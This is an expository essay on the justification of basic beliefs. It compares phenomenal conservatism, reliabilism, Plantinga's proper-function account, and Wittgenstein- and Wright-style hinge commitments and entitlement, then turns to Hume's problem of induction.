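In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), Huemer defends *phenomenal conservatism*, the principle that if it seems to you that *p*, you thereby have at least some justification for believing *p*, unless you have a defeater. The principle applies to perception, memory, introspection and intuition, so Anna has some justification for believing that she had coffee because she seems to remember having it. She doesn't need evidence that her memory is reliable, and she doesn't even need to have noticed that she is relying on it.

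Huemer's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a blood test at noon that finds no caffeine. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the appearance is untrustworthy. If Anna learns that her new sleeping pills cause vivid false memories, she can no longer rely on her memory of drinking coffee, even though what she learned isn't evidence that she didn't drink any.

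A cruder view, doxastic conservatism, is that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it. It implies that someone is justified in believing that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even, with no evidence either way, if he already believes it. Richard Foley added the case of a man whose evidence falls just short of justifying a belief, and who could make up the shortfall by believing it anyway. Huemer's view avoids both results, because believing something doesn't make it seem true.

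Huemer's main argument is that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. We believe what we do because of how things seem to us, and a belief is justified only if it is based on something that can justify it. So if seemings justify nothing, no belief is justified, including the belief that Huemer is wrong. This resembles Plantinga's argument against the classical rule and has the same limit. Huemer himself says it shows that the opposing theories are self-defeating, but does not directly show that his own is true.

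BonJour replied that perhaps only some appearances justify beliefs. Huemer answers that whatever distinguishes those appearances from the rest must be relevant to justification and must also influence what people believe. Otherwise, people would be believing for a reason that doesn't justify their beliefs. He invents a theory on which the only appearance that justifies a belief is the appearance that the theory itself is true. This theory isn't self-defeating, but nobody would take it seriously.

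Many people believe they will go to heaven because they want to. Such wishful thinking is not an easy counterexample to the principle, because wanting something to be true is different from its seeming true. Huemer's entry describes a mother who cannot bear the thought that her son is a criminal, and so believes that a court wrongly convicted him. She is strongly inclined to believe in his innocence, but he need not *seem* innocent to her, and if he doesn't, the principle gives her belief no support.

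Fear is harder to deal with. A person who is afraid that there are ghosts has a mental state that represents ghosts, but nobody thinks her fear is a reason to believe in them, so Huemer needs to explain why a seeming is any better. He and James Pryor, who holds a similar view about perception, reply that a seeming presents its content as true and a fear does not. That may be right, but fear can also change how things seem. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill is afraid, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her, and without her knowing it, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. By Huemer's principle, she now has some justification for believing that Jack is angry, though she would have had none if she had gone straight from the fear to the belief without looking at him.

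Defenders have several replies. Matthew Skene thinks that critics confuse Jill with her belief. He says that she is irrational, but that her belief is rational given how Jack looks to her. Chris Tucker grants that she can be blamed and that her belief could not be knowledge, but he thinks it is justified. Huemer compares her to someone who unknowingly did something that made him hallucinate, and argues that this would not make the person's belief in what he seems to see unjustified.

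Huemer's comparison is the weakest of the three replies, because Jill's groundless fear is arguably bad thinking, while swallowing the wrong pill is not. Suppose Anna has sworn off coffee, and her dread of having broken her vow gives her a vivid false memory of drinking some. She would have had the memory whether or not she drank any, so it doesn't show whether she did. But because she knows nothing about its cause, it is still reasonable for her to believe it. Huemer and his critics disagree mainly about which of these facts matters for justification.

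Some seemings have no apparent basis. Peter Markie imagines looking at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, having it seem to him that somebody planted it on April 24, 1914. Michael Tooley imagines someone to whom it seems that one religion is true and that he ought to kill everybody who rejects it. Huemer replies that any ordinary person has defeaters for these beliefs, because she knows that people can't tell the date a tree was planted by looking at it and that religions contradict one another. He adds that the principle grants only *some* justification, and that acting on a belief with terrible practical consequences may require a great deal. These are good answers about ordinary people, but Huemer accepts that the strange belief has some justification for someone who lacks the background knowledge.

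### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, and many of the beliefs they produce are false. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. How reliable the process must be is vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that it should produce true beliefs well over half the time. Reasoning needs a second rule, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. A belief reached by inference is justified if the premises were justified and the process usually leads from true premises to true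 conclusions.

According to *reliabilism*, then, Anna's belief is justified if her memory is reliable, even if she has no idea that it is. The belief may not be basic in quite the way Huemer supposes. She saw and tasted the coffee this morning and believed she was drinking it, and her memory may simply have kept that belief. If so, the belief is still justified because perception originally justified it, even though she doesn't now infer it from anything else.

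Anna's belief also illustrates what philosophers call the *generality problem*, because the process that produced it can be described in several ways. It could be "remembering", "remembering what one had for breakfast", or "remembering one instance of something one does nearly every day". The last could be much less reliable than the others, since people who drink coffee every morning can easily mix up their mornings. We can't use Goldman's theory to judge whether her belief is justified until we settle which description counts. Jack Lyons would use the exact psychological process, including conditions that affect its accuracy, such as how much attention Anna was paying. Others would use the descriptions that people naturally give. Martin Jönsson showed subjects film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and found that the subjects largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters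 reached them. The more reliable the subjects thought the process was, the more likely they were to call the belief justified. This supports Goldman's account of how people judge justification, though people could all be using the wrong description.

BonJour's best-known objection concerns Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. The belief comes from a reliable process, so it is justified under Goldman's rule, but from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

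Goldman later suggested that Norman has a defeater, because he ought to realise that he should not believe such things. Critics replied that we can change the story to remove the defeater. Goldman also proposed that people keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and condemn Norman because clairvoyance resembles a process on the unreliable list. This might explain our reaction, but it leaves open whether the reaction is correct. Lyons restricts basic beliefs to those from systems that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. He thinks we are suspicious of Norman because we imagine that his power came from something like an accident with radioactive waste. If Norman belonged to an alien species that had evolved clairvoyant organs, Lyons thinks we would call his belief justified.

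Phenomenal conservatives seem to do better here, since nothing *seems* to Norman to be the case. But they lose this advantage if Norman has a vivid impression that the President is in New York, because Huemer's principle then gives him some justification for believing it, whether his clairvoyance is perfect or worthless.

The other famous objection is about a reliable person's deceived twin. Descartes asked how he could know that a demon wasn't deceiving him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* separates this from a newer question, which is whether the demon's victims have justified beliefs. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, describes Norma, who is walking in a park, and her psychological duplicate Vicki, who is floating in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. According to a simple reliabilist, Vicki's beliefs are unjustified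 because her perception is unreliable, although she responds to her experiences exactly as Norma does. If Anna had a twin in a vat who remembered coffee that never existed, many people would say that the twin was just as justified in believing in it as Anna is.

Some reliabilists accept the result and call Vicki rational or blameless, but not justified. "Blameless" is too weak. A man who reasons by very bad principles, and has no way to find this out, is also blameless, and Vicki seems to be doing better than he is. "Rational" fits her better, but then reliabilists and their opponents may be using "justified" for two different things that are both worth having.

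Others ask whether Vicki's methods are reliable in some other world. In 1986 Goldman suggested using "normal worlds", possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He dropped this two years later, partly because he could not say whose beliefs, or which of them, should count. Stewart Cohen had also given him an example of aliens who detect clairvoyance waves as we detect light. Their beliefs would be justified, although clairvoyance doesn't work in worlds we consider normal. Ernest Sosa suggested that we call Vicki's beliefs justified because her methods are reliable in *our* world. As Graham points out, the claim that the aliens' clairvoyant beliefs are justified would then be true when the aliens make it and false when we do.

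### Proper function and the Great Pumpkin

Plantinga thought that reliability was not enough, because a process can be reliable by accident. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) he gave an account of *warrant*, his name for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. He used "justification" more narrowly, for having done one's intellectual duty, but his account competes with Goldman's over what makes a basic belief a good one. For a belief to have warrant,

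- the faculties that produce it must be working properly;
- they must be in the kind of environment they were made for;
- the part of their design that governs the belief must aim at truth;
- the design must be a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are very probably true.

Anna's memory is working properly on an ordinary morning, and its function is to record what happened. Her belief that she had coffee is therefore properly basic, and if she holds it firmly enough, she knows it. The requirement that the design aim at truth excludes some beliefs that healthy minds produce. A patient's confidence that she will recover may help her recover, so perhaps her mind is working properly, but the purpose of that confidence is survival, not accuracy. If Norman's clairvoyance comes from a brain injury, the beliefs it gives him lack warrant however often they are right. Vicki's beliefs also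 lack warrant, because human perception is not suited to a vat.

Sosa objected to Plantinga's account with a different kind of duplicate. Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a perfect copy of Anna. The copy opens her eyes and sees a tree. Nobody designed her and she has no evolutionary history, so on Plantinga's account she has no properly functioning faculties and doesn't know the tree is there. Many philosophers find that hard to accept and would rather say that what she knows depends on how well her eyes work, not on where they came from.

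Plantinga's interest in basic beliefs came from religion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 1983 that belief in God can be among the foundations. He thought believers no more need an argument for God's existence than Anna needs one for her belief about her breakfast. He anticipated the objection that if belief in God can be properly basic, so can any other belief. He called this the Great Pumpkin objection, after the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which a boy called Linus waits in a pumpkin patch every Halloween for the Great Pumpkin.

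Plantinga replied that rejecting one rule about basic beliefs doesn't commit a person to accepting every candidate. Someone can reject the logical positivists' test for whether a sentence has meaning without concluding that nonsense verse is meaningful. He also argued that basic beliefs have grounds. Anna has her experience of remembering, and he thought believers in God have comparable grounds, for example when they look at the night sky and find themselves convinced that God made it. He said nobody has such grounds for believing in the Great Pumpkin. He thought we should work out the right rule by collecting clear examples of properly basic beliefs and the circumstances in which people hold them, and that Christians may include belief in God among their examples even if atheists disagree.

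Carrier's essay repeats the philosopher Keith Parsons's objection that if we may simply assume Christianity, we may as easily assume "Great Pumpkinism". This is unfair to Plantinga, who was not defending simple assumption. The philosopher Michael Martin made a better objection to Plantinga's last step. A community of voodoo believers could collect its own examples, include voodoo among them, and arrive at a rule that its beliefs satisfy.

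Plantinga answered in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that such a community could make the same claim, but this would not make the claim true. Its beliefs have warrant only if they come from faculties that aim successfully at truth. He applied the same condition to his own belief in God. If God exists, He has probably given people a faculty for detecting Him, so belief in God probably has warrant. If God does not exist, it probably has none. This explains how belief in the Great Pumpkin could lack warrant while belief in God has it. But it cannot persuade a neutral person that belief in God does have warrant, because she would have to decide whether God exists before she could tell whether the belief was properly basic.

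### What the believer can tell

The accounts treat Anna's belief and the awkward cases differently.

| Account | What justifies Anna | Must she be able to tell that her belief is justified? | What it lets in that perhaps it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical foundationalism | Direct awareness of her present experience, plus an inference to the coffee | Yes, on most versions: the ground is in plain view | Very little; it has trouble letting in the coffee |
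| Phenomenal conservatism | Her seeming to remember | No, but the seeming must be part of her experience | Beliefs due to seemings that fear or a brain malfunction produced |
| Reliabilism | The reliability of her memory | No | Norman's belief about the President |
| Proper function | A memory that works as designed, in the right surroundings | No | Beliefs from a well-designed faculty that she has no idea she possesses |

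The regress of reasons restarts if every belief is justified only when the believer can tell what justifies it. Norman's case makes this requirement tempting, and BonJour once insisted on it. He argued that if Anna's belief is justified because it comes from memory, she needs to be justified in believing that it comes from memory and that such beliefs are likely to be true. Her belief then depends on two others and is not basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same requirement would defeat coherentism, which Klein questioned in much the same way.

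Michael Bergmann argues that philosophers who drop the demand lose their main reason for objecting to reliabilism. They wanted a justified belief to look better than a lucky guess to the person who holds it, and he thinks an experience can't provide this assurance unless the person also has a justified belief about what the experience shows. This seems too strong. Anna's belief about her coffee does look different to her from a guess, because she remembers the coffee, and she doesn't need a theory of memory to notice the difference. But she can't rule out, just by remembering, that she is Vicki's neighbour in the vats. Whether she could use her memory to show that her memory is reliable is a further problem, and Huemer's and Goldman's views both seem to let her do this too easily.

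All the accounts except the classical one agree that Anna's belief is justified without support from other beliefs, because she seems to remember, her memory is reliable, and it is working as it should. The disputed examples each have only some of these features. Jill has a seeming but isn't reliable, while Norman is reliable even though nothing seems to him to be the case. So we can reject the claim that a person who has run out of reasons must be believing without justification, without first deciding which account is right.

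Sometimes opposite things seem obvious to two people, and neither can give a further reason. According to Huemer, both may begin with some justification, but learning of the disagreement may give each a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the belief. Goldman and Plantinga would ask whose faculties are better suited to the question, and the two people may be unable to tell.

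## Hinge commitments and entitlement: relied on without evidence

When a person's reasons stop at some belief, foundationalists look for whatever justifies that belief. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some certainties have no justification and need none. He worked on this idea in the last eighteen months of his life, in rough notes that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. Most philosophers who accept such *hinge commitments* reject the premise that a person may reason only from what is justified. Crispin Wright keeps more of that premise. He thinks we have a right, which he calls *entitlement*, to rely on some things without evidence.

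### Moore's hands

Wittgenstein was reacting to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Proof of an External World* (1939), Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that there are things outside our minds. He admitted he could not prove he had hands but claimed to know it. In an earlier paper he had listed other things he claimed to know, including that the earth had existed for many years before he was born.

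Wittgenstein agreed that these things are certain, but he objected to Moore's claim to "know" them. In his view, someone who knows something should be able to say how she knows it, and her grounds should be surer than the claim they support. Moore had no such grounds. Wittgenstein wrote that, in normal circumstances, his having two hands was "as certain as anything that I could produce in evidence for it". If Moore had looked down and seen no hands, he would have suspected his eyes. Wright (2004) writes in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* that seeing one's hands usually confirms that one's eyes are working, not that one has hands. But a patient waking from surgery on a badly damaged hand does not know whether he still has two hands, and he can find out by looking.

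Wright allows that Moore's certainty may rest on evidence, namely a lifetime's experience of having hands. But Moore would also be treating that experience as better evidence than one strange glimpse to the contrary. Wittgenstein's point is that Moore didn't learn this ranking from experience, because he needed some such ranking before he could learn from experience at all.

Wittgenstein also argued that doubt presupposes certainty. Someone who doubts whether this is a hand has to use the word "hand" with its usual meaning. Wittgenstein thought that a person who is certain of no fact can't be certain what her words mean either, so she would fail to express a doubt. A doubt also needs a reason. If a man kept turning his hands over and checking that they weren't a trick done with mirrors, we might hesitate to call this doubting. Every test also relies on something it does not test. A historian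 checking a story about Napoleon doesn't check whether every report of him comes from forgery or illusion.

Wittgenstein compared the things we exempt from doubt to hinges. Our questions and doubts depend on them staying fixed: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He denied that we exempt them only because we lack the time to investigate everything. Even an inquirer with endless time would have to take some things for granted in order to inquire at all. He wrote that the difficulty is to realise how groundless our believing is.

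Danièle Moyal-Sharrock calls this a knock-down objection to radical scepticism in her half of *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), which she wrote with Duncan Pritchard. It seems weaker than that. Most people are certain what "unicorn" means although there are no unicorns, so being certain what "hand" means doesn't require that there be a hand here. The point about testing shows that every inquiry leaves something untested, but not that every inquiry leaves the same thing untested. A sceptic also doesn't have to be in doubt. She may feel as sure of her hands as Moore did, and argue only that none of us can justify that certainty by our own standards.

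Moyal-Sharrock replies that this sceptic demands knowledge of things we must accept before anything can count as known. Whether the reply is good depends on what a hinge is, and Wittgenstein's followers disagree about that.

### What a hinge is

According to Moyal-Sharrock, a hinge is closer to a rule of grammar than to a proposition, so it can't be true or false. In ordinary circumstances, Moore's "Here is a hand" only puts into words a rule for talking and thinking about hands, though it looks like a report of something he had observed. People show their certainty by acting on it, as when someone reaches for a cup without first checking that she has a hand. A rule needs no evidence, so on this view the sceptic's complaint that we have none is misplaced.

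However, "I have two hands" does seem to be true of most people and false of some. Moyal-Sharrock relies here on Wittgenstein's remark that the same sentence can be something to test at one time and a rule for testing at another. The patient after surgery uses it as something to test, while Moore uses it as a rule. But suppose the patient looks, finds both hands and is soon as sure of them as Moore was. He seems to still believe the same thing, with more confidence, and it is hard to see when it stopped being true.

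Pritchard agrees that we don't know our hinges, but he thinks they are propositions. In *Epistemic Angst* (2015), he says they differ from ordinary beliefs in the attitude we take to them. A belief can amount to knowledge only if it responds to reasons, and hinge commitments don't. Nobody became convinced that she has hands by weighing evidence, and a clever argument wouldn't change her mind. Pritchard thinks each of these particular certainties expresses one general conviction, that we are not radically mistaken in what we believe. He uses this account to block a familiar sceptical argument. A woman knows that she was born in 1980, which entails that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. The sceptic says that if she doesn't know the universe is older than that, she can't know she was born in 1980. Pritchard replies that the rule behind this argument applies to beliefs formed by deduction,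 and that her conviction about the universe is a hinge commitment, which no reasoning produces.

As Moyal-Sharrock reports, Annalisa Coliva takes the hinge "The earth has existed for a very long time" to be both a judgement, which can be true, and a rule. In *Extended Rationality* (2015) she develops this into a view about assumptions. An experience as of a hand justifies someone in believing that there is a hand, but only given the assumption that there is a physical world. Nobody has a justification for that assumption. It is still rational to make it, because being rational consists partly in forming beliefs on the evidence of the senses, and nobody can do that without assuming a physical world. This argument covers only very general assumptions. It also shows at most that people who go by the evidence have to assume a physical world, which doesn't make it any more likely that there is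 one.

| Philosopher | What a hinge is | Can it be true or false? | Why we may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyal-Sharrock | A rule, shown in how people act | No | A rule needs no grounds |
| Pritchard | A commitment that does not respond to reasons | Yes | No reason supports it, but all giving of reasons depends on it |
| Coliva | An unjustified assumption | Yes | Making it is part of being rational |
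| Wright | A proposition that we trust | Yes | We are entitled to trust it |

Wright's position is the most useful for deciding which starting assumptions are acceptable, because he sets conditions that an assumption can fail to meet.

### Wright's conditions

In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a pair of papers by Wright and Davies, Wright agrees with the sceptic that we have no evidence, and can get none, for some of the propositions on which our other beliefs depend. The sceptic concludes that we have no *warrant* for them, but Wright argues that this doesn't follow, because evidence is only one kind of warrant. He uses "warrant" more broadly than Plantinga did, for anything that makes it rational to accept a claim.

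In his example, he counts the books on a shelf in his office and gets 26. He describes how he would find out what he may take for granted when counting them.

1. Identify the *cognitive project*, which is a question together with a way of answering it. Here the question is how many books there are, and the method is to look and count.
2. Identify its presuppositions. A claim is a presupposition if doubting it beforehand would commit a rational person to doubting the project. Wright presupposes that his eyes and memory are working, and that books are not popping in and out of existence while he counts.
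3. Ask whether there is sufficient reason to believe that the presupposition is false. If there is, he has no entitlement to it.
4. Ask what would happen if he tried to justify it. He is entitled to it only if the attempt would rely on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

Wright could have his eyes tested, but he would then have to rely on them to read the optician's report, so the presupposition that his eyes are working passes the last test. He may go ahead if the project is also worth attempting, meaning that success would be a gain and failure would be no worse than not trying. Anna, who remembers having coffee this morning, is likewise entitled to assume that her memory is working. She loses that entitlement at the third step if she learns that her new sleeping pills cause false memories.

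Wright proposes that a result is no stronger than our warrant for those of its presuppositions that we have some specific reason to question. Someone may object that the answer "26" is no more secure than the weakest thing he presupposed in reaching it. Wright replies that nobody could meet this standard, since checking every presupposition would mean checking the presuppositions of the checks.

A person doesn't need to go through any of these steps to be entitled. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), Wright compares entitlements to moral rights, which people have whether or not they have heard of them. A small child who believes what she sees is within her rights, even though she doesn't know that eyes can go wrong. Tyler Burge had already used the word "entitlement" for a right to rely on perception, memory and what other people tell us. Burge's entitlements support the beliefs that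 these sources produce, while Wright's apply to the background conditions that the sources depend on.

### Trust, and whether it is only convenient

Wright says that we are entitled to trust our presuppositions rather than believe them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that rational belief requires evidence.

Acting as if hinge commitments were true is not enough to support the beliefs that depend on them. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only food is strange, brightly coloured fruit. Crusoe should eat it, because he will die if he doesn't and can do no worse if he does. But he can eat it while fully expecting it to poison him. Suppose instead that someone has to measure a table, and the only tape measure she has may be inaccurate. She may as well use it, but she can't rationally believe that the table is 1.75 metres long while staying undecided about the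 tape's accuracy. Trust, as Wright understands it, excludes such doubt but still needs little or no evidence.

Pritchard objects that this gives us only a practical reason to carry on as if our hinges were true, and the sceptic never denied that doing so is practical. Wright replies that practical reasons depend on a person's goals, and the goals here are true beliefs and understanding. He sees no reason not to call such reasons "epistemic", meaning to do with knowledge.

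Wright then gives an example that is a problem for his own reply. A demon offers to teach him powerful new methods of mathematical proof if he can bring himself to believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), which nobody has proved. Believing it would lead him to many other true beliefs, but there would still be something wrong with believing it without a proof. Wright therefore adds the requirement that a real entitlement must serve the goals of inquiry without compromising the standards of inquiry.

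He argues that trusting our hinges meets this requirement because the standard it seems to violate, that we should accept nothing without evidence, is incoherent. We can judge what counts as evidence for what only if we already accept some things, so we can't require evidence before accepting anything. This seems right, but it shows only that accepting some things without evidence is no lapse. Accepting a particular thing without evidence may still be one. For example, a rule against believing Goldbach's conjecture without support is coherent.

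Wright's conditions also leave a large gap. He concedes that "there is a material world" fails the fourth of them, because when we try to justify it we have no idea where to begin, rather than facing an endless series of checks. His conditions entitle us to trust our eyes on a particular occasion, provided we already accept that there is a material world. For that belief itself, he only sketches a further kind of entitlement.

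### Leaching and alchemy

If Anna merely trusts that her memory is working, it may seem that she merely trusts that she had coffee. Wright calls this problem *leaching*, and compares it to damp rising through a building. Anna takes some risk by trusting her memory without evidence. If her belief that she had coffee inherits that risk, she doesn't know that she had coffee, because knowledge is supposed to exclude risk of that kind.

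Wright answers that the coffee belief does not inherit the risk. The risk lies in accepting something without evidence, and Anna has evidence about the coffee, since she remembers drinking it. She takes on trust that her remembering is good evidence. Wright repeats this answer in 2014 but admits that the problem returns one level up. Anna may know that she had coffee, and may be entitled to say that she knows, but she does not know that she knows. Many people could accept that, but it leaves Anna's knowledge depending on whether her memory is in fact working, much as a reliabilist would say. Wright adds that she is entitled to claim that knowledge.

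His answer required him to accept that evidence for a claim is not always evidence for what follows from it. Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees some striped animals and takes them for zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. What she sees is evidence that they are zebras, but apparently not evidence that they aren't painted mules, since painted mules would look the same.

Martin Davies, who wrote the other paper in the 2004 pair, raised the opposite worry, *alchemy*, in which mere trust is turned into evidence as an alchemist would turn lead into gold. Suppose evidence does pass from a claim to its consequences. The visitor starts by merely trusting that nobody has painted the animals. She looks, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not painted mules. She now has evidence for what she previously took on trust, even though she never checked for paint.

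Wright could say that this never happens, because in such cases evidence for a claim doesn't carry over to what the claim entails. But Aidan McGlynn argued that it must, using two principles that are hard to reject. If the visitor has evidence that the animals are zebras, she has evidence that they are either zebras or not painted mules. Since no zebra is a painted mule, this is equivalent to the claim that they are not painted mules. Evidence for a claim is also evidence for its equivalents, so she has evidence that they are not painted mules.

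Wright now concedes that the visitor gets evidence that the animals are not painted mules, but he denies that this should make her more confident of it than she was when she took it on trust. He illustrates this with probabilities of 0.5 for a claim like "these are zebras" and 0.95 for a background condition like "these are not painted mules". The full calculation is even less favourable to alchemy than he says. His figures leave 0.05 for painted mules and 0.45 for undisguised animals of other kinds. When the visitor sees the stripes, she can rule out those other animals, so the probability of zebras rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. But the probability of painted mules also rises, from 0.05 to about 0.09, so she should be slightly *less* confident than before that the animals are not painted mules.

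It is odd to call this evidence that the animals are not painted mules. The puzzle probably arises because "evidence for" a claim can mean either something that makes it more probable or something that leaves it highly probable. McGlynn's argument fails in the first sense, because the stripes raise the probability that the animals are zebras but lower the probability of the either-or claim. It succeeds in the second sense, but the stripes add no new support, since the visitor was just as confident before she looked. Wright's more cautious conclusion, that any evidence we have for our hinges depends on our already trusting them, holds either way.

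### Whether any cherished belief can be a hinge

If people may rely on some things without evidence, someone is bound to claim the same right for whatever they believe. Wright considers a gambler who predicts the results of horse races at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. His method depends on the dice being a good guide to the races. He isn't entitled to assume this without evidence, because anyone can write down his predictions and compare them with the results. That check relies on eyesight and record-keeping, which are more secure than his assumption about the dice.

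A harder case is a man who believes in wood spirits, which he says leave no physical trace and which he detects by a special sense. He seems to pass both of Wright's tests. Nobody can check the sense against the facts, so there may be no sufficient reason to think it unreliable, and he could test it only by using it again. In reply to a similar case, Wright says that someone may be entitled to trust that a faculty is working without being entitled to any view about what sort of thing it detects. This denies the man an entitlement to accept that spirits exist, but for the same reason it leaves the rest of us without an entitlement to accept that the material world exists. Wright also asks what would prevent an entitlement to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods". Ten years later he still called distinguishing entitlements from prejudices perhaps the biggest challenge facing his theory, and he left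 it for another occasion.

In *Trust Responsibly*, Jakob Ohlhorst agrees that Wright's conditions leave entitlement arbitrary, since in the right circumstances they would allow almost any hinge commitment. He adds the condition that a person's trust must be part of exercising an intellectual virtue, meaning a good disposition or capacity for finding things out. Virtue and trust depend on each other, because nobody can exercise good eyesight or careful judgement without trusting some hinges. Under the added condition, a man who clings to his belief in spirits because it comforts him, and avoids anyone who might argue, is not entitled to it.

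Ohlhorst's condition works better for careless believers than for careful ones. Suppose the man grew up among people who all believe in the spirits, and he is honest, attentive and willing to listen to critics. If those qualities are enough for virtue, he is entitled to his belief. If virtue also requires that his way of forming beliefs usually leads to the truth, he probably isn't. But we would have to use our own hinges to judge that, and he would reach a different verdict using his. The condition may well draw the line in the right place, but it won't necessarily help two people on opposite sides agree where the line is, which is one way deep disagreements arise.

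Pascal Engel thinks the trouble goes back to the idea of a hinge. In *Epistemic Norms and the Limits of Epistemology* (2016), he presents hinge theorists with a dilemma. If hinges are not the kind of thing that can be known or justified, they fall outside epistemology, which then can't recommend one set of hinges over another. If they fall within epistemology, they look like ordinary knowledge, and we can ask how people know them. Moyal-Sharrock accepts the first alternative, and so has no epistemic objection to the believer in spirits. Wright tries to find a position between the two, in which hinges have a warrant that is not knowledge but is still open to criticism. Engel's dilemma doesn't rule out such a position, but Wright hasn't fully established one, because he can't yet say where entitlement ends.

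Pritchard uses the problem to defend religious faith. Critics often call religious belief irrational because it ultimately rests on a commitment that no reasons support. He replies that everyone's beliefs, including the critics', rest on hinge commitments of this kind, so the lack of reasons can't be a special objection to religion. He calls the view *quasi-fideism*. A fideist holds that faith as a whole neither has nor needs rational support. Pritchard says this only of a believer's most basic commitments, and thinks that her other religious beliefs can have ordinary reasons behind them. He also differs from Plantinga, who thought that belief in God could have warrant without argument. Pritchard thinks that basic religious convictions, like the conviction that one has hands, have no rational standing.

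The argument succeeds against a critic who objects only that religious convictions lack reasons, but it doesn't show that they are hinges. People who lose their faith, sometimes because of arguments, go on doing history and arithmetic as well as before, whereas someone who lost the conviction that the past was real could not go on doing history. Many believers also have doubts, and they and their friends understand what those doubts are about. Pritchard can reply that losing faith changes everything for a devout person, and that hinges can differ from person to person. But then belief in a wood spirit could also be a hinge for someone devoted enough. And by Wright's standards, a believer would still have to answer any strong evidence against her conviction, such as the amount of suffering in the world, because an entitlement lapses when there is sufficient reason to think the claim false.

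### Certainties that gave way

Wittgenstein thought that hinges can change over time. He compared them to the bed of a river, which itself shifts while the water flows over it. Part of the bank is hard rock that hardly changes, and part is sand that the river washes away in one place and deposits in another. A proposition that people once tested can harden into one they use to test others, and later become fluid again.

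In 1950 Wittgenstein counted it among his certainties that he had never been on the moon. Wright explains that doubting this would have been disruptive because Wittgenstein would have had to suppose that he had forgotten the entire journey, and that somebody had kept the means of making it secret from everyone else. Behind this was a more general certainty, which no longer holds, that nobody had ever been there. If a man in 1950 had said that he had just come back from the moon, his listeners would have judged him by what they were certain of, rather than weighing his testimony, and concluded that he was joking or ill.

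Two men walked on the moon in July 1969, the year *On Certainty* was published, and people believed their account when they returned. Witnesses could now refute the proposition that nobody had been to the moon, which people had previously used to judge whether a witness was credible. People were still able to inquire after this change.

Hinge theorists can each describe the change. Moyal-Sharrock can say that a sentence stopped expressing a rule. Pritchard holds that particular hinges shift as a person's other beliefs do, while her general conviction that she isn't radically mistaken stays the same. Wright says that a proposition can serve as a standard to a greater or lesser degree, and that discoveries can stop it from serving as one. His description fits best, because people gave up this certainty for ordinary reasons, after engineers built rockets that worked.

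In 1950 a sensible person was sure that she had hands and that nobody had been on the moon, and she would have thought anyone who denied either was mad. Evidence has since overturned the second belief. This is a problem for the view that hinges never respond to evidence, and it suggests that how certain a belief feels may not show whether it is a hinge.

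## Whether induction and our own faculties can vouch for themselves

Anna can defend her trust in her memory by saying that it has hardly ever been wrong. A person who expects the sun to rise can likewise say that such predictions usually come true. If a method's good record can support it, people have to take less on trust than Wright thought. But Anna knows her memory's record mainly by remembering it, and the success of past predictions is a guide to future ones only if the future resembles the past.

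### Hume's dilemma

David Hume asked in 1739, and again more briefly in 1748, how we draw conclusions about what we haven't observed from what we have. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. This inference seems to rely on what philosophers now call the *Uniformity Principle*, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought only two kinds of argument for this principle were possible and that neither could work.

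A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. The claim that nature will change and the next loaf of bread will poison us is probably false, but it isn't contradictory, so no demonstration can rule it out. A probable argument relies on experience. Hume objected, as Russell later did, that such arguments take for granted "the very point in question".

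Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, separates Hume's argument from the sceptical conclusion that people draw from it. If Hume is right, no chain of reasoning leads from the fact that bread has nourished us to the belief that the next loaf will. That belief is unjustified only if justification requires such a chain, and many foundationalists deny that it does. Some commentators think Hume never drew the sceptical conclusion. He said that custom, not reason, makes us expect bread to nourish us, and he suspected that this instinct serves us better than reasoning would. Russell was more alarmed, and wrote in 1946 that if nobody can solve the problem, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

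The Uniformity Principle is also vague about which patterns will continue. Having been under 40 on every birthday so far gives a woman no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. Samir Okasha and John Norton argue that inductions have no rule in common, so there is no single principle that they all assume and that Hume could show to be circular. But an induction about bread still depends on facts about bread, which people also learned from experience.

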